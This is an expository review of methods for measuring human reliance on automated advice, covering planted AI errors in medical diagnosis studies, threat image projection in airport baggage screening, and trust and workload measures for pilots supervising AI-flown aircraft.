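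Practice may have hidden some of the harm, because the unaided round always came first. Errors of a single grade may also be less harmful than larger ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which planted errors did much more damage. When the suggested category was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

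Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans that included false alarms from an AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of the falsely flagged scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable both times. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune.

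### Clinicians who matched a real AI's mistakes

Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, studied errors made by a real model, BiTNet, which suggests diagnoses from ultrasound images of the biliary tract, which carries bile from the liver. Eleven clinicians at a Thai hospital, from general practitioners to specialist radiologists, diagnosed the same 150 images with and without the tool, in sessions four weeks apart. Five worked without the tool first, and six with it first. Accuracy was four points higher in the second session than in the first, which suggests that practice could also have affected the glaucoma results.

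The AISIM (AI similarity) score is the share of a clinician's answers that match the AI's suggestions, with each answer scored 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. A clinician and a model can reach the same diagnosis independently, so the researchers compared how often clinicians matched the suggestions with and without seeing them. They used a mixed-effects model to allow for differences between clinicians and between images.

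Seeing the suggestions multiplied the odds of a match by about 4.8 across all images, and still by about 3.8 when the AI's top three suggestions were all wrong. The odds are the probability of a match divided by the probability of no match.

The figure of 3.8 multiplies the odds of a match, not its probability. If clinicians had matched the wrong suggestions 10 per cent of the time without seeing them, seeing them would have raised the odds from 0.11 to 0.42, and the share of matches to about 30 per cent. If the share had started at 2 per cent, it would have risen only to about 7 per cent.

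The estimate for wrong suggestions is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.6 to 8.8, compared with 3.9 to 5.7 for all images. The effect of BiTNet's worst mistakes could therefore be modest or very large. A mimic is meant to solve this problem, although BiTNet's errors have the advantage of being real.

In interviews, seven of the 11 clinicians said they looked at the image again when the AI disagreed with them, and the other four said they mostly trusted their own judgement. Their diagnoses still moved towards the AI's mistakes, although neither answer suggests that they simply deferred to it. AISIM measures this movement only on average. A clinician who diagnoses the same image twice, a month apart, may change her answer for reasons unrelated to the AI.

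### Two ratios from a first and a final judgement

Researchers can track reliance within a single case with the judge-advisor protocol. The person makes a first judgement, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final judgement (*More Isn't Always Better*, 2026). Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used this kind of sequence.

Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses in this way.

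| First judgement | Advice | Cases | Final judgement right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 |

The doctor was right 70 times at first, the machine 80 times and the final judgement 81 times. Two ratios, which the review credits to Schemmer and colleagues (2023), describe how the doctor handled disagreement:

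- Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong judgements that the doctor corrected after right advice. Here it is 15/20, or 0.75.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right judgements that the doctor kept against wrong advice. Here it is 6/10, or 0.60.

The advice led to 15 corrections and four new mistakes, a net gain of 11 cases.

A simpler method counts how often people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. The doctor's final answer agreed with right advice in 75 of 80 cases, or 94 per cent, and the doctor rejected wrong advice in 6 of 20, or 30 per cent. But in 60 of those 75 cases, the doctor had already chosen the right answer. *Explain To Decide* (2023) criticises the simpler method because it cannot separate good judgement about the advice from coincidental agreement. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) likewise restricts its measures of appropriate reliance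 to cases where the person and the AI first disagree.

The ratios also show how the net gain depends on the AI's accuracy. If a is the number of cases where only the advice is right, and b the number where only the doctor's first judgement is right, the net gain is 0.75a − 0.40b. With a = 20 and b = 10, the doctor gains 11 cases. A less accurate AI might give a = 8 and b = 20, and the same doctor would then lose two cases overall. The advice does more harm than good when b is more than about 1.9 times a.

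Ratios based on few cases are uncertain. A ratio of six out of ten has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.31 to 0.83, even if the cases are independent. A test therefore needs enough cases where the doctor starts out right and the advice is wrong, and testers can't know beforehand which cases those will be.

The ratios also leave out cases where the first judgement and the advice are both wrong. The AI's agreement may then stop a doctor from looking again. They also don't show why someone changed an answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists gave their reasons for changing their ratings of mammograms, which were fairly evenly divided: the AI had pointed out something they had missed, they trusted it more than themselves, or they had another or unclear reason.

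### Lee's four families of metrics

Both ratios describe reliance during one test. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes a wider set of measures for judging whether a person and an AI are ready to work together. Most need only a log of first judgements, advice, final judgements and correct answers. The table applies one measure from each family to the 100 diagnoses above.

| Family | Question | Example of a measure | Result |
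|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What happened? | Final errors where the doctor's first judgement or the machine was right | 9 cases |
| Reliance and interaction | How did people use the AI? | Agreement with right advice minus agreement with wrong advice | 94% − 70% = 24 points |
| Safety and harm | What went wrong? | Right first judgements that became wrong | 4 cases |
| Learning and readiness | What changed over time? | Change in the 24-point figure between sessions | Needs a second session |

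The families overlap despite their different names. Lee's reliance family includes the measure "changed-to-wrong", and the safety family includes "AI-harm". Both count first judgements that were right but became wrong, so they always give the same number, and reporting both adds no evidence.

The name "AI-harm" also implies that the AI caused the error. A doctor may change a right answer to a wrong one just from looking at the image again, and the formula would still count the change as harm from the AI. Testers could estimate how often this happens by asking a comparison group to reconsider their answers without advice.

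Lee built the proposal from measures in earlier studies, presents no new data, and calls the scheme a starting point that needs testing in each field. Support for its parts is uneven. Many studies have measured outcomes and reliance, but most of those in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* treated each decision as a one-off, and 20 of the 22 used novices. Evidence for the learning measures would have to show that people who score well on them later use the AI more safely at work.

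### How a first judgement changes the final one

Asking people to answer before they see the advice may change the behaviour being measured, because people who have committed to an answer can be reluctant to give it up. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and the other eight recorded their own judgements before seeing it.

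Those who committed first revised 70 of their 10,560 judgements, which was 5 per cent of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. They reported 65 per cent of the findings that the AI had flagged, compared with 71 per cent in the other group. They were less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. On findings where radiologists usually agree with one another, they were right 66 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 per cent for the other group, and 94 per cent of the time when the AI was right, compared with 96 per cent.

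A test that asks doctors for their own judgement first may therefore make them look more resistant to advice than they would be in a hospital where the AI's output appears with the image. The effect on overall performance may be small. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to use a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start or after giving their own assessment. Those who used it from the start scored 85 per cent and the others 82 per cent. This difference was not significant, but those who used it from the start did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

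That trial also revealed a problem specific to chatbots. The physicians who answered before consulting the system pasted their answers into it along with the case. The researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the physicians' answers influenced it. If the advice depends on the doctor's first judgement, the AI may repeat the doctor's mistakes, and the test will contain fewer useful disagreements. A mimic avoids this because its advice is fixed in advance.

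Testers could measure the effect of the protocol by showing a second group the advice immediately. They could not calculate the ratios for that group, but they could compare its final accuracy with that of the group that judged first, both when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

### Unrealistic error rates and suspicious participants

Sánchez objects that the mammogram experiment, with 12 wrong suggestions in its 40 test cases, had an error rate far above that of systems in clinical use. The same objection applies to the glaucoma study, where 30 per cent of the advice was wrong. Arithmetic can correct part of this problem. If the eye doctors had responded to correct and wrong advice as they did in the test, but the AI had been wrong only 5 per cent of the time, they would have scored 0.95 × 63.9 + 0.05 × 47.9, or about 63 per cent.

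But doctors may not respond in the same way to a more accurate AI. If they noticed that an AI was wrong only 5 per cent of the time, they would probably follow it more. They would gain more from right advice, but they might also miss more of the remaining errors. The calculation is therefore only a first estimate. Testers could check it by giving different groups different error rates, though low rates would require many more photographs to produce enough errors. A set of 120 photographs contains 36 planted errors at a 30 per cent error rate, but only six at 5 per cent.

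Frequent errors may also lead participants to suspect that the advice is fake or that somebody is testing them. They would then probably reject more of it, which would raise relative self-reliance and lower relative AI reliance. Dratsch and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the advice correct in the first ten cases. Kashiwagi and colleagues told participants that the system was highly accurate. Both methods encourage trust, so they may bias the results the other way, making doctors seem more easily misled than they would be by a tool introduced with ordinary warnings.

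In their closing questionnaire, Kashiwagi and colleagues asked the doctors about the AI's influence and their attitudes to AI in eye care, but not whether they had suspected planted errors. Adding that question would take almost no extra effort. Testers could also compare early and late cases of similar difficulty, since growing suspicion should make people less willing to accept advice as the session goes on.

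## Airport baggage screeners, and planted threats when real ones almost never occur

Airports have a more extreme version of the problem that leads testers to plant wrong advice for doctors. Screeners look for bombs, guns and knives in X-ray images of passengers' bags, but real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one in a career. A screener who would catch every bomb then has the same record as one who would miss every bomb, with none found and none known to have got through.

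Inspecting more harmless bags does not show how often a screener misses threats. In the upper bound of 3/n on a failure rate, n counts only trials in which the failure could have happened, and a screener who has inspected 200,000 harmless bags has had no such trials. Someone who cleared all of those bags without looking would have been right every time. Many airports therefore add artificial threats to the images.

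### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection (TIP) is software that inserts X-ray images of prohibited items into the images of real bags during normal work. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how it worked at one European airport. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 threat images each. Most of the images were of bombs, and the libraries showed each item from four angles. For 2.9 per cent of passengers' bags, the software chose a threat image at random and merged it into the bag's X-ray image at a random position.

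A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the planted image. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive. The system records a hit or a miss for every planted threat, so the airport builds up a hit rate for each screener and each type of threat. The average screener at this airport received 345 planted threats every six months, which implies about 12,000 bags screened in that time.

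European Union rules require extra training for screeners who fall below a set hit rate, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to these scores. In the UK, the contractor QinetiQ says in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it creates the threat items and reviews the finished images for the authorities.

### Separating ability from readiness to raise an alarm

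A hit rate alone can mislead, because a screener who sent every bag to be searched would score 100 per cent. Signal detection theory corrects for this by also using the false alarm rate, the share of harmless bags that the screener calls suspicious. It assumes that each bag gives the screener some amount of evidence for a threat. The amounts follow one normal distribution for harmless bags and another, with a higher mean, for bags with threats. The screener raises an alarm when the evidence passes a cut-off.

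With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Some cues are more equal than others*, give the two standard measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the screener can tell threats from harmless items, as the distance between the means of the two distributions in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off. It is zero midway between the two means and negative when the screener is more inclined to say yes.

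| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| After | 95% | 25% | 2.32 | −0.49 |

The screener in this example catches more threats after the change but has become slightly worse at telling threats from harmless items. If only the cut-off had moved, a hit rate of 95 per cent would have meant a false-alarm rate of about 18 per cent, not 25. Among 10,000 bags with 100 threats, the change would catch five more threats and cause 1,485 more needless searches. An airport might still accept that, since d′ does not account for how much worse a missed bomb is than a delay.

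Small tests measure d′ imprecisely. With 100 threats and 100 harmless bags both before and after, the fall of 0.24 would have a standard error of about 0.35, so chance could easily explain the fall.

TIP often supplies only the hit rate. The system that Buser and colleagues studied gave only totals for the real bags that screeners rejected, and many of those bags contained electronics that passengers should have taken out or too much liquid, so the researchers could not calculate false alarm rates or d′. Another form of TIP shows complete images of prepared bags, some of them harmless, and can measure both hit and false alarm rates. It works only where screeners cannot see the actual bag, as with checked luggage.

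### Why people miss rare threats

People are more likely to miss a target when it seldom appears. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, attribute this to a shift in how people respond, which in signal detection theory means a higher criterion. Such a shift makes sense for somebody who only wants to be right as often as possible. If a share p of bags contains a threat, the best criterion for that purpose is c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′. For a screener with a d′ of 2.56, it gives these results:

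| Bags with a threat | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 12.5% | 70% | 2% |
| 2.9% | 46% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 8% | under 0.01% |

The screener's ability is the same in every row. Real screeners know that missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless bag, so they should not follow this rule. The table therefore does not predict their scores, but it shows how strongly rarity could affect a hit rate.

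One purpose of TIP is to counter this effect by making threats more common, so it changes the performance it measures. A screener's TIP score reflects performance when about one bag in 35 contains a planted threat, and doesn't show how well the same person would do without the system.

### How many planted threats a score needs

Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They measured the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than chance. To do so, they repeatedly split each person's results into two halves and calculated how closely the halves agreed. The data fit the Spearman–Brown formula well. It predicts that if a test has reliability r, a test k times as long will have reliability kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

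About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 as long as the average hit rate stayed below 90 per cent, and 200 would give 0.82 according to the formula. The researchers consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining. As hit rates rose over the four years, screeners' scores became more alike, which made the screeners harder to rank. In the last six months, a reliability of 0.8 would have required 324 planted threats per screener, and 82 per cent of screeners had seen fewer.

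Scores for individual threat types are much less certain than the overall score. If a screener finds 90 of 100 threats, the 95 per cent interval for the true hit rate runs from about 83 to 94 per cent. Knives made up about 15 per cent of one of the airport's libraries, so the same 100 threats might include 15 knives. If the screener finds 13 of them, the interval for knives runs from about 62 to 96 per cent.

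The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The researchers could therefore check whether scores on planted images predict the detection of real objects. Joint activity testing has no such comparison for its extended curves. Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of 1,184 covert tests. A TIP hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of success, which would raise the detection rate from 79 per cent to about 85 per cent.

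TIP can therefore help an airport tell stronger screeners from weaker ones. It is less useful for estimating how many real threats they would catch, because screeners scored higher on planted images than in covert tests. Even the covert tests used ordinary staff or recruits following a protocol, and a determined attacker might hide a bomb better.

### Threats that look planted

Some inserted images are easy to recognise as fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their airport, and the screeners rated 34 per cent as unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle in a neatly packed bag. Others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

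Screeners judged 65 per cent of the images unrealistic for loose items in trays, compared with 8 per cent for bags and suitcases. Putting more threats in bags would help, but the researchers advise against leaving trays out altogether, because screeners might then stop paying attention to trays.

Screeners may also remember threats they have seen before. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise in hit rates came from better detection and how much from familiarity with the library. At the average rate, someone who worked all four years would have seen each item about four or five times, even though the airport replaced a tenth of its images each year. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images more often.

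Feedback also carries a risk, because screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no planted image. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests, which teach screeners that a threat can be real.

### Screeners with automated explosives detection

The machines in that study had no automated detection of explosives, so TIP tested the screeners alone. Other X-ray machines raise an alarm by drawing a red frame around anything that might be explosive. Airports can let screeners decide whether each alarm is right, or have every bag with an alarm searched.

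Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, ran two experiments comparing unaided screening with two ways of handling automated explosives alarms, either searching every bag that set one off or letting screeners decide. Experienced screeners already detected complete bombs well, and the aid improved only their detection of bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator that make a bomb recognisable. Screeners with less than a year's experience detected both better with the aid. Searching every bag that set off an alarm gave better detection than letting screeners decide, but slightly more false alarms.

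A later experiment varied the aid's reliability. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes the three simulated aids. One resembled the equipment then in use, another gave fewer false alarms but missed more explosives, and the third was active for only a quarter of bags.

| Simulated aid | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Alarms that were right | Alarms that screeners followed |
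|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment then in use | 86% | 20% | 1.92 | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.84 | 30% | 32% |

The aids in the top two rows were equally good at telling explosives from harmless items, as measured by d′, and differed only in how readily they raised an alarm. But screeners followed 48 per cent of alarms from one and 28 per cent from the other. With the equipment then in use, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms for bare explosives. CASRA interprets this as a cry-wolf effect, in which people who get frequent false alarms learn to ignore correct ones too.

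Part of the difference between 28 and 48 per cent may reflect only how many of the alarms were correct. Screeners who always followed 70 per cent of correct alarms and 10 per cent of wrong ones would follow 28 per cent of all alarms if 30 per cent were correct, and 40 per cent if half were correct. The share of correct alarms that screeners ignore is therefore better evidence of a cry-wolf effect than the share of all alarms they follow.

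False alarms are also a bigger problem at a real checkpoint, where planted and covert threats together account for explosives in only 1 to 2 per cent of images. At 1 per cent, only about 4 per cent of alarms from the equipment then in use would be correct, compared with 30 per cent in the experiment. Screeners might ignore even more correct alarms there. However, the three aids covered only two levels of correct alarms, 30 and 50 per cent, which are too few to extend a trend down to 4 per cent.

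The overall false alarm rate hardly differed between the three aids, because screeners dismissed most of the wrong alarms. They also followed correct alarms more often than wrong ones, so they weren't ignoring alarms at random.

### Bombs that the aid missed

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, made the threats harder to find by building them into laptops and other electronic devices. They analysed results from 98 screeners, who each inspected 384 images, 16 of them with bombs. Experts drew the alarms by hand, marking 12 of the bombs and 34 harmless images. One group saw the devices in separate trays without alarms. The other two groups had alarms, one with the devices in trays and one with the devices inside packed bags.

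| With the aid | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms that screeners ignored | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms that screeners followed | 13% | 8% |
| Bombs without an alarm that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |

Together these figures imply that screeners with the aid found a little over half of the bombs in trays and about 39 per cent of those in bags, although the aid alone marked 75 per cent. The aid still improved the screening of trays, but the experiment cannot show whether it helped with bags, because no group inspected packed bags without it.

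Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners relied too much on the aid when it raised no alarm. That may be right, but only four of the bombs had no alarm, and those four may have been hard to see. The researchers could separate the two explanations by leaving out the alarm on different bombs for different screeners, as testers do with a mimic AI.

In a later experiment, screeners were much better at finding the bombs that the aid missed. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) used bombs that were not built into electronics. The aid again marked 75 per cent of them, and screeners found 90 to 93 per cent overall. Even if they found every marked bomb, they must have found at least 60 per cent of the unmarked ones. Trained screeners can usually recognise a bomb's wires and detonator, which a laptop conceals. The effect of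 a machine's miss therefore seems to depend on how well people can do the task without the machine.

The 2025 experiment was mainly meant to test alarms in the wrong place, such as a frame around a harmless object in a bag with a knife elsewhere. All 99 screeners in the analysis received the same number of wrong alarms. In one group these were all on harmless bags, in another they were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere, and in a third they were half of each. The share of knives that screeners found was about 8 percentage points lower in the second and third groups than in the first. An aid for one kind of threat can therefore make people worse at finding another, which a test with only bombs would not show.

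The cause is less clear. The mixed group had half as many misplaced alarms as the group that received only misplaced alarms, but it detected knives no better. The researchers suggest that people whose wrong alarms always appeared on bags with another threat learned to look elsewhere in the image. Tracking screeners' eye movements could help test this.

Both papers recommend searching every bag that triggers an alarm. A rough estimate from the 2022 results for packed bags is that this would raise detection from about 39 to 80 per cent, and needless searches from about 3.5 to 12 per cent of harmless bags. The team's d′ would rise from about 1.5 to 2.0, so the gain would not come only from searching more bags. The estimate assumes that screeners would treat bags without an alarm as before, and it would be too optimistic if they paid less attention to those bags.

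### Newer detectors based on machine learning

Researchers, not a working detector, produced the alarms in these experiments. Developers have since built machine learning systems that look for many kinds of prohibited item. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) presents a detector that uses three public collections of X-ray images, and *STING-BEE* (2025) works towards a baggage inspection model that handles both images and language. Scores on image collections measure only the machine component of the human-machine team.

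*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares a detection model with human inspectors on 33,819 images, using an expert's second judgement as the correct answer. Readers can calculate signal detection measures for both the model and the inspectors from the paper's counts.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human inspectors | 90.3% | 4.9% | 2.96 |
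| Detection model | 96.1% | 19.7% | 2.61 |

The model found more prohibited items, but the inspectors were better at telling them from harmless ones. This resembles the earlier example of a screener who became more willing to say yes. The model found 840 items that the inspectors missed, and missed 339 that they found. Searching every bag that either of them rejected would catch all of these items, but would also mean searching about 23 per cent of the harmless bags.

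Both hit rates are probably too high, because the counts leave out items that the inspectors and the model both missed. Both found 7,448 items, so if their misses were independent, there would be about 339 × 840 / 7,448, or 38, items that both missed. There could be many more if the same items are hard for both. The counts also don't show how inspectors would respond to the model's alarms.

Threat image projection could help to test that at a working checkpoint, but what the trial measures depends on whether the system inserts the threat before or after the detector processes the image. If it inserts the threat afterwards, the detector cannot raise an alarm for it, and the trial shows only what screeners do when the machine misses something. If it inserts the threat first, the detector can respond as it would to a real item, provided the inserted image is realistic enough for the software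 as well as for people. An airport that recorded the order, whether the detector raised an alarm, and the screener's decision could measure separately how often screeners ignore correct alarms and how often they find what the machine misses.

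## Pilots and AI-flown aircraft, and the measurement of trust, workload and coordination

Testers can score a baggage screener's decision on every bag, but a pilot supervising an AI-flown aircraft may not touch the controls for minutes at a time. A successful flight doesn't show whether the pilot was watching closely or had stopped paying attention, so testers have to take measurements of the pilot during the flight.

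Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme, funded several attempts to do this. Its test problem was the dogfight, a close-range battle between fighter aircraft. According to Breaking Defense (2024), ACE aimed to increase human trust in the autonomous aircraft that the US military hopes to use in combat. The AI would manoeuvre the aircraft while the pilot managed the wider mission.

### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

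The AI first flew in a simulator. *AlphaDogfight Trials* describes a contest in which AI agents, programs that chose an aircraft's manoeuvres, fought one another before the winner faced a human F-16 pilot. In August 2020 the winning agent won all five dogfights against the pilot. Even if the five fights were independent, the upper bound on the agent's chance of losing the next one would be about 45 per cent. The contest was also a component test, because the agent had no human teammate.

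DARPA and the US Air Force then put AI agents into the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board who could switch the AI off. In 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports 21 test flights in total and says the safety pilots never needed to take over. Officials would not give the AI's record of wins and losses, citing national security.

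With 21 independent flights and no takeovers, the upper bound on the share of flights that would need a takeover is about 13 per cent. The lack of takeovers is also ambiguous, because a pilot who trusted the AI too much would take over too rarely. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* says that dogfighting was a problem to solve before testing AI in the air more widely, and was never the end goal.

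Later flights gave the AI harder tasks. According to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*, student test pilots took missile-evading agents through more than 100 test points, and engineers could write and test an update within hours. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that in April 2026 agents on the X-62A used infrared sensor data to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights. The article does not give the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate.

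By July 2026 an AI agent was also flying an ordinary F-16 fitted with a conversion kit developed under ACE. The pilot on board can use a switch to change between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026). DARPA plans to use these aircraft to develop AI for combat beyond visual range, with human pilots eventually commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft. Both 2026 announcements describe what the machine did, but neither gives results on the pilots' attention or workload, which researchers had studied in a different aircraft.

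### What the sensors recorded in Iowa's jets

The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory fitted sensors to L-29s, small two-seat training jets. In early ACE flights, a safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands, while the pilot under test sat in the back and experienced the jet as if the AI were flying it. Like the mimic AI in the studies of doctors, this setup let researchers study people's reactions without a finished AI. It also exposed the pilots to the physical forces of a real dogfight.

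In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) tested nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. The pilots worked on a mission manager's task while monitoring the agent flying their aircraft. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, estimated their mental workload in real time and recorded how well they did the second task.

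A pilot who keeps looking up to check the AI has less time for the second task, so neglect of that task may be a sign of distrust. Highland and colleagues proposed three indicators of trust: whether the pilot disengaged the AI, how the pilot divided their gaze between checking the AI and other work, and the pilot's workload.

None of these indicators shows whether the trust was deserved. A pilot who spends 30 seconds of a two-minute fight checking the AI, rather than 90, is using time well if the AI is reliable and taking a serious risk if it isn't. Highland and colleagues left it to future work to classify trust as appropriate, too high or too low. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human – AI Trust* likewise describes matching pilots' trust to the AI's abilities as a next step, after the company SoarTech and its partners had measured and modelled that trust.

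To help with this step, researchers could plant errors by having the agent fly some scenarios badly, within safe limits, and see whether pilots checked it and took over more often. Pilots whose behaviour stayed the same would be trusting or distrusting the agent regardless of how well it flew.

An eye tracker records where the pilot looked, but not what the pilot understood. Estimates of workload often rely on heart activity, which also responds to heat, fear and hard turns. In *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, Thompson (2022) set out to identify how workload varies with the distance between aircraft, their relative positions and the pilot's other tasks. Repeating the same manoeuvre with an easy and a difficult second task could help separate mental from physical strain.

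More recently, Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, report that an attention calibration system, which directs pilots' attention, improved their task performance, raised their trust and lowered their workload. The pilots flew in real aircraft, but the researchers simulated the AI's control. The better performance is encouraging. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because a system that made pilots trust a bad agent more would produce the same result.

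The Iowa jets have since flown under real AI control. UK Defence Journal describes a demonstration with Lockheed Martin in which a person in another jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s. This person supervised two aircraft without being aboard either, so measures developed for a pilot who can feel the AI's manoeuvres may not apply.

### Questionnaires and paused simulations

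Testers can also ask pilots directly about their trust in a system. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four concern how well they understand the system, and five concern how well it performs. If a pilot averages 3 for understanding and 6 for performance, the overall mean of 4.7 hides the pilot's confidence in a system whose limits they don't clearly understand. Testers should report the two scores separately. TOAST measures attitudes, so its scores may not match how pilots act.

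Workload is the demand a task places on a person's limited capacity. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures it with six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well the person thinks they performed. In the original version, people also choose the more important factor in each of the 15 possible pairs, and these choices determine how much each rating counts toward the overall score. Many researchers skip this step and take a simple average.

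People usually complete the NASA-TLX after a task, so it can miss short peaks in workload. If a pilot's workload is 20 out of 100 for most of a five-minute flight but 95 for 20 seconds, the average over the flight is only 25. The pilot may have been unable to respond to an emergency during those 20 seconds. Physiological assessment, which the Pentagon's 2024 test manual requires, can help detect such peaks because sensors record continuously.

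Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. To measure it, testers pause a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the pilot questions, such as where the nearest enemy aircraft is, whether it is a threat and where it will be in 30 seconds. They then check the answers against the simulator's records, so the score doesn't depend on how aware the pilot feels.

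The pauses interrupt the task and are impossible in a real dogfight. After a few of them, pilots may start memorising whatever they expect the testers to ask about. The method also depends on memory. A pilot who knows exactly which display to check may perform well in flight but fail a question when the screens are blank.

### Whether movement predicts how well a pair performs

These measures are worth collecting only if they help predict performance. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, list about 25 measures for the team alone, from information flow to workload transfer. They argue that their framework shows whether a team is effective in general, not only in the task that testers observed. A list of measures cannot support that claim without evidence that they predict performance.

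Hedley, Bennett and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence from a simple computer game in *The Relationship Between Teaming Behaviours and Joint Capacity of Hybrid Human-Machine Teams*. Two players each moved a paddle from side to side to deflect balls. The researchers kept data from 63 pairs of people and from 288 people who played with a machine partner. They first had to measure the players separately, so in one condition each player could hit only balls of their own colour. In the other conditions, either player could hit any ball, and players were instructed either to work together or to compete.

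The researchers used a capacity coefficient to compare each pair with two players who neither help nor hinder each other:

C = p(A) × p(B) − p(AB)

Here p(A) and p(B) are the shares of balls that the two players miss when they play separately, and p(AB) is the share that the pair misses when both can hit any ball. If the players acted independently, a ball would get past only when both missed it. Players who miss 30 and 20 per cent separately should then miss 6 per cent together. If they actually miss 10 per cent, C is 0.06 − 0.10, or −0.04. A negative score means that playing together has hurt their performance, and a positive score means that it has helped.

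Both kinds of team scored below zero on average. Human pairs did better than human-machine pairs and gained more from working together. Their score was 0.05 higher when they collaborated than when they competed, which means they missed five fewer balls in every hundred. For people with a machine partner, the difference was one ball in a hundred.

The benchmark is demanding. With three balls per player, six are in play, and to meet the benchmark a player who faced three balls alone would have to be just as good at reaching all six. A paddle can't be in two places at once, so some of the shortfall may have nothing to do with teamwork. The coefficient's range also depends on skill, and in the example above even a perfect team could score only 0.06.

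Hedley and colleagues then tested whether the players' movements predicted the coefficient. They measured the distance between the paddles and how often the paddles' movements were closely correlated over short periods. The table gives the share of the variation in joint capacity that each measure explained.

| Measure | Human pairs, collaborating | Human pairs, competing | Human-machine pairs, collaborating | Human-machine pairs, competing |
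|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between paddles | 31% | 39% | 39% | 37% |
| Closely correlated movement | 7% | 18% | 3% | 3% |

Pairs did better when their paddles were further apart and moved less alike, probably because they covered more of the screen and didn't chase the same balls. For human-machine pairs, distance was a useful predictor of performance, but correlated movement was almost useless. Distance explained 39 per cent of the variation in these pairs' performance, so predictions based on it would have errors only about 22 per cent smaller than guessing the average every time.

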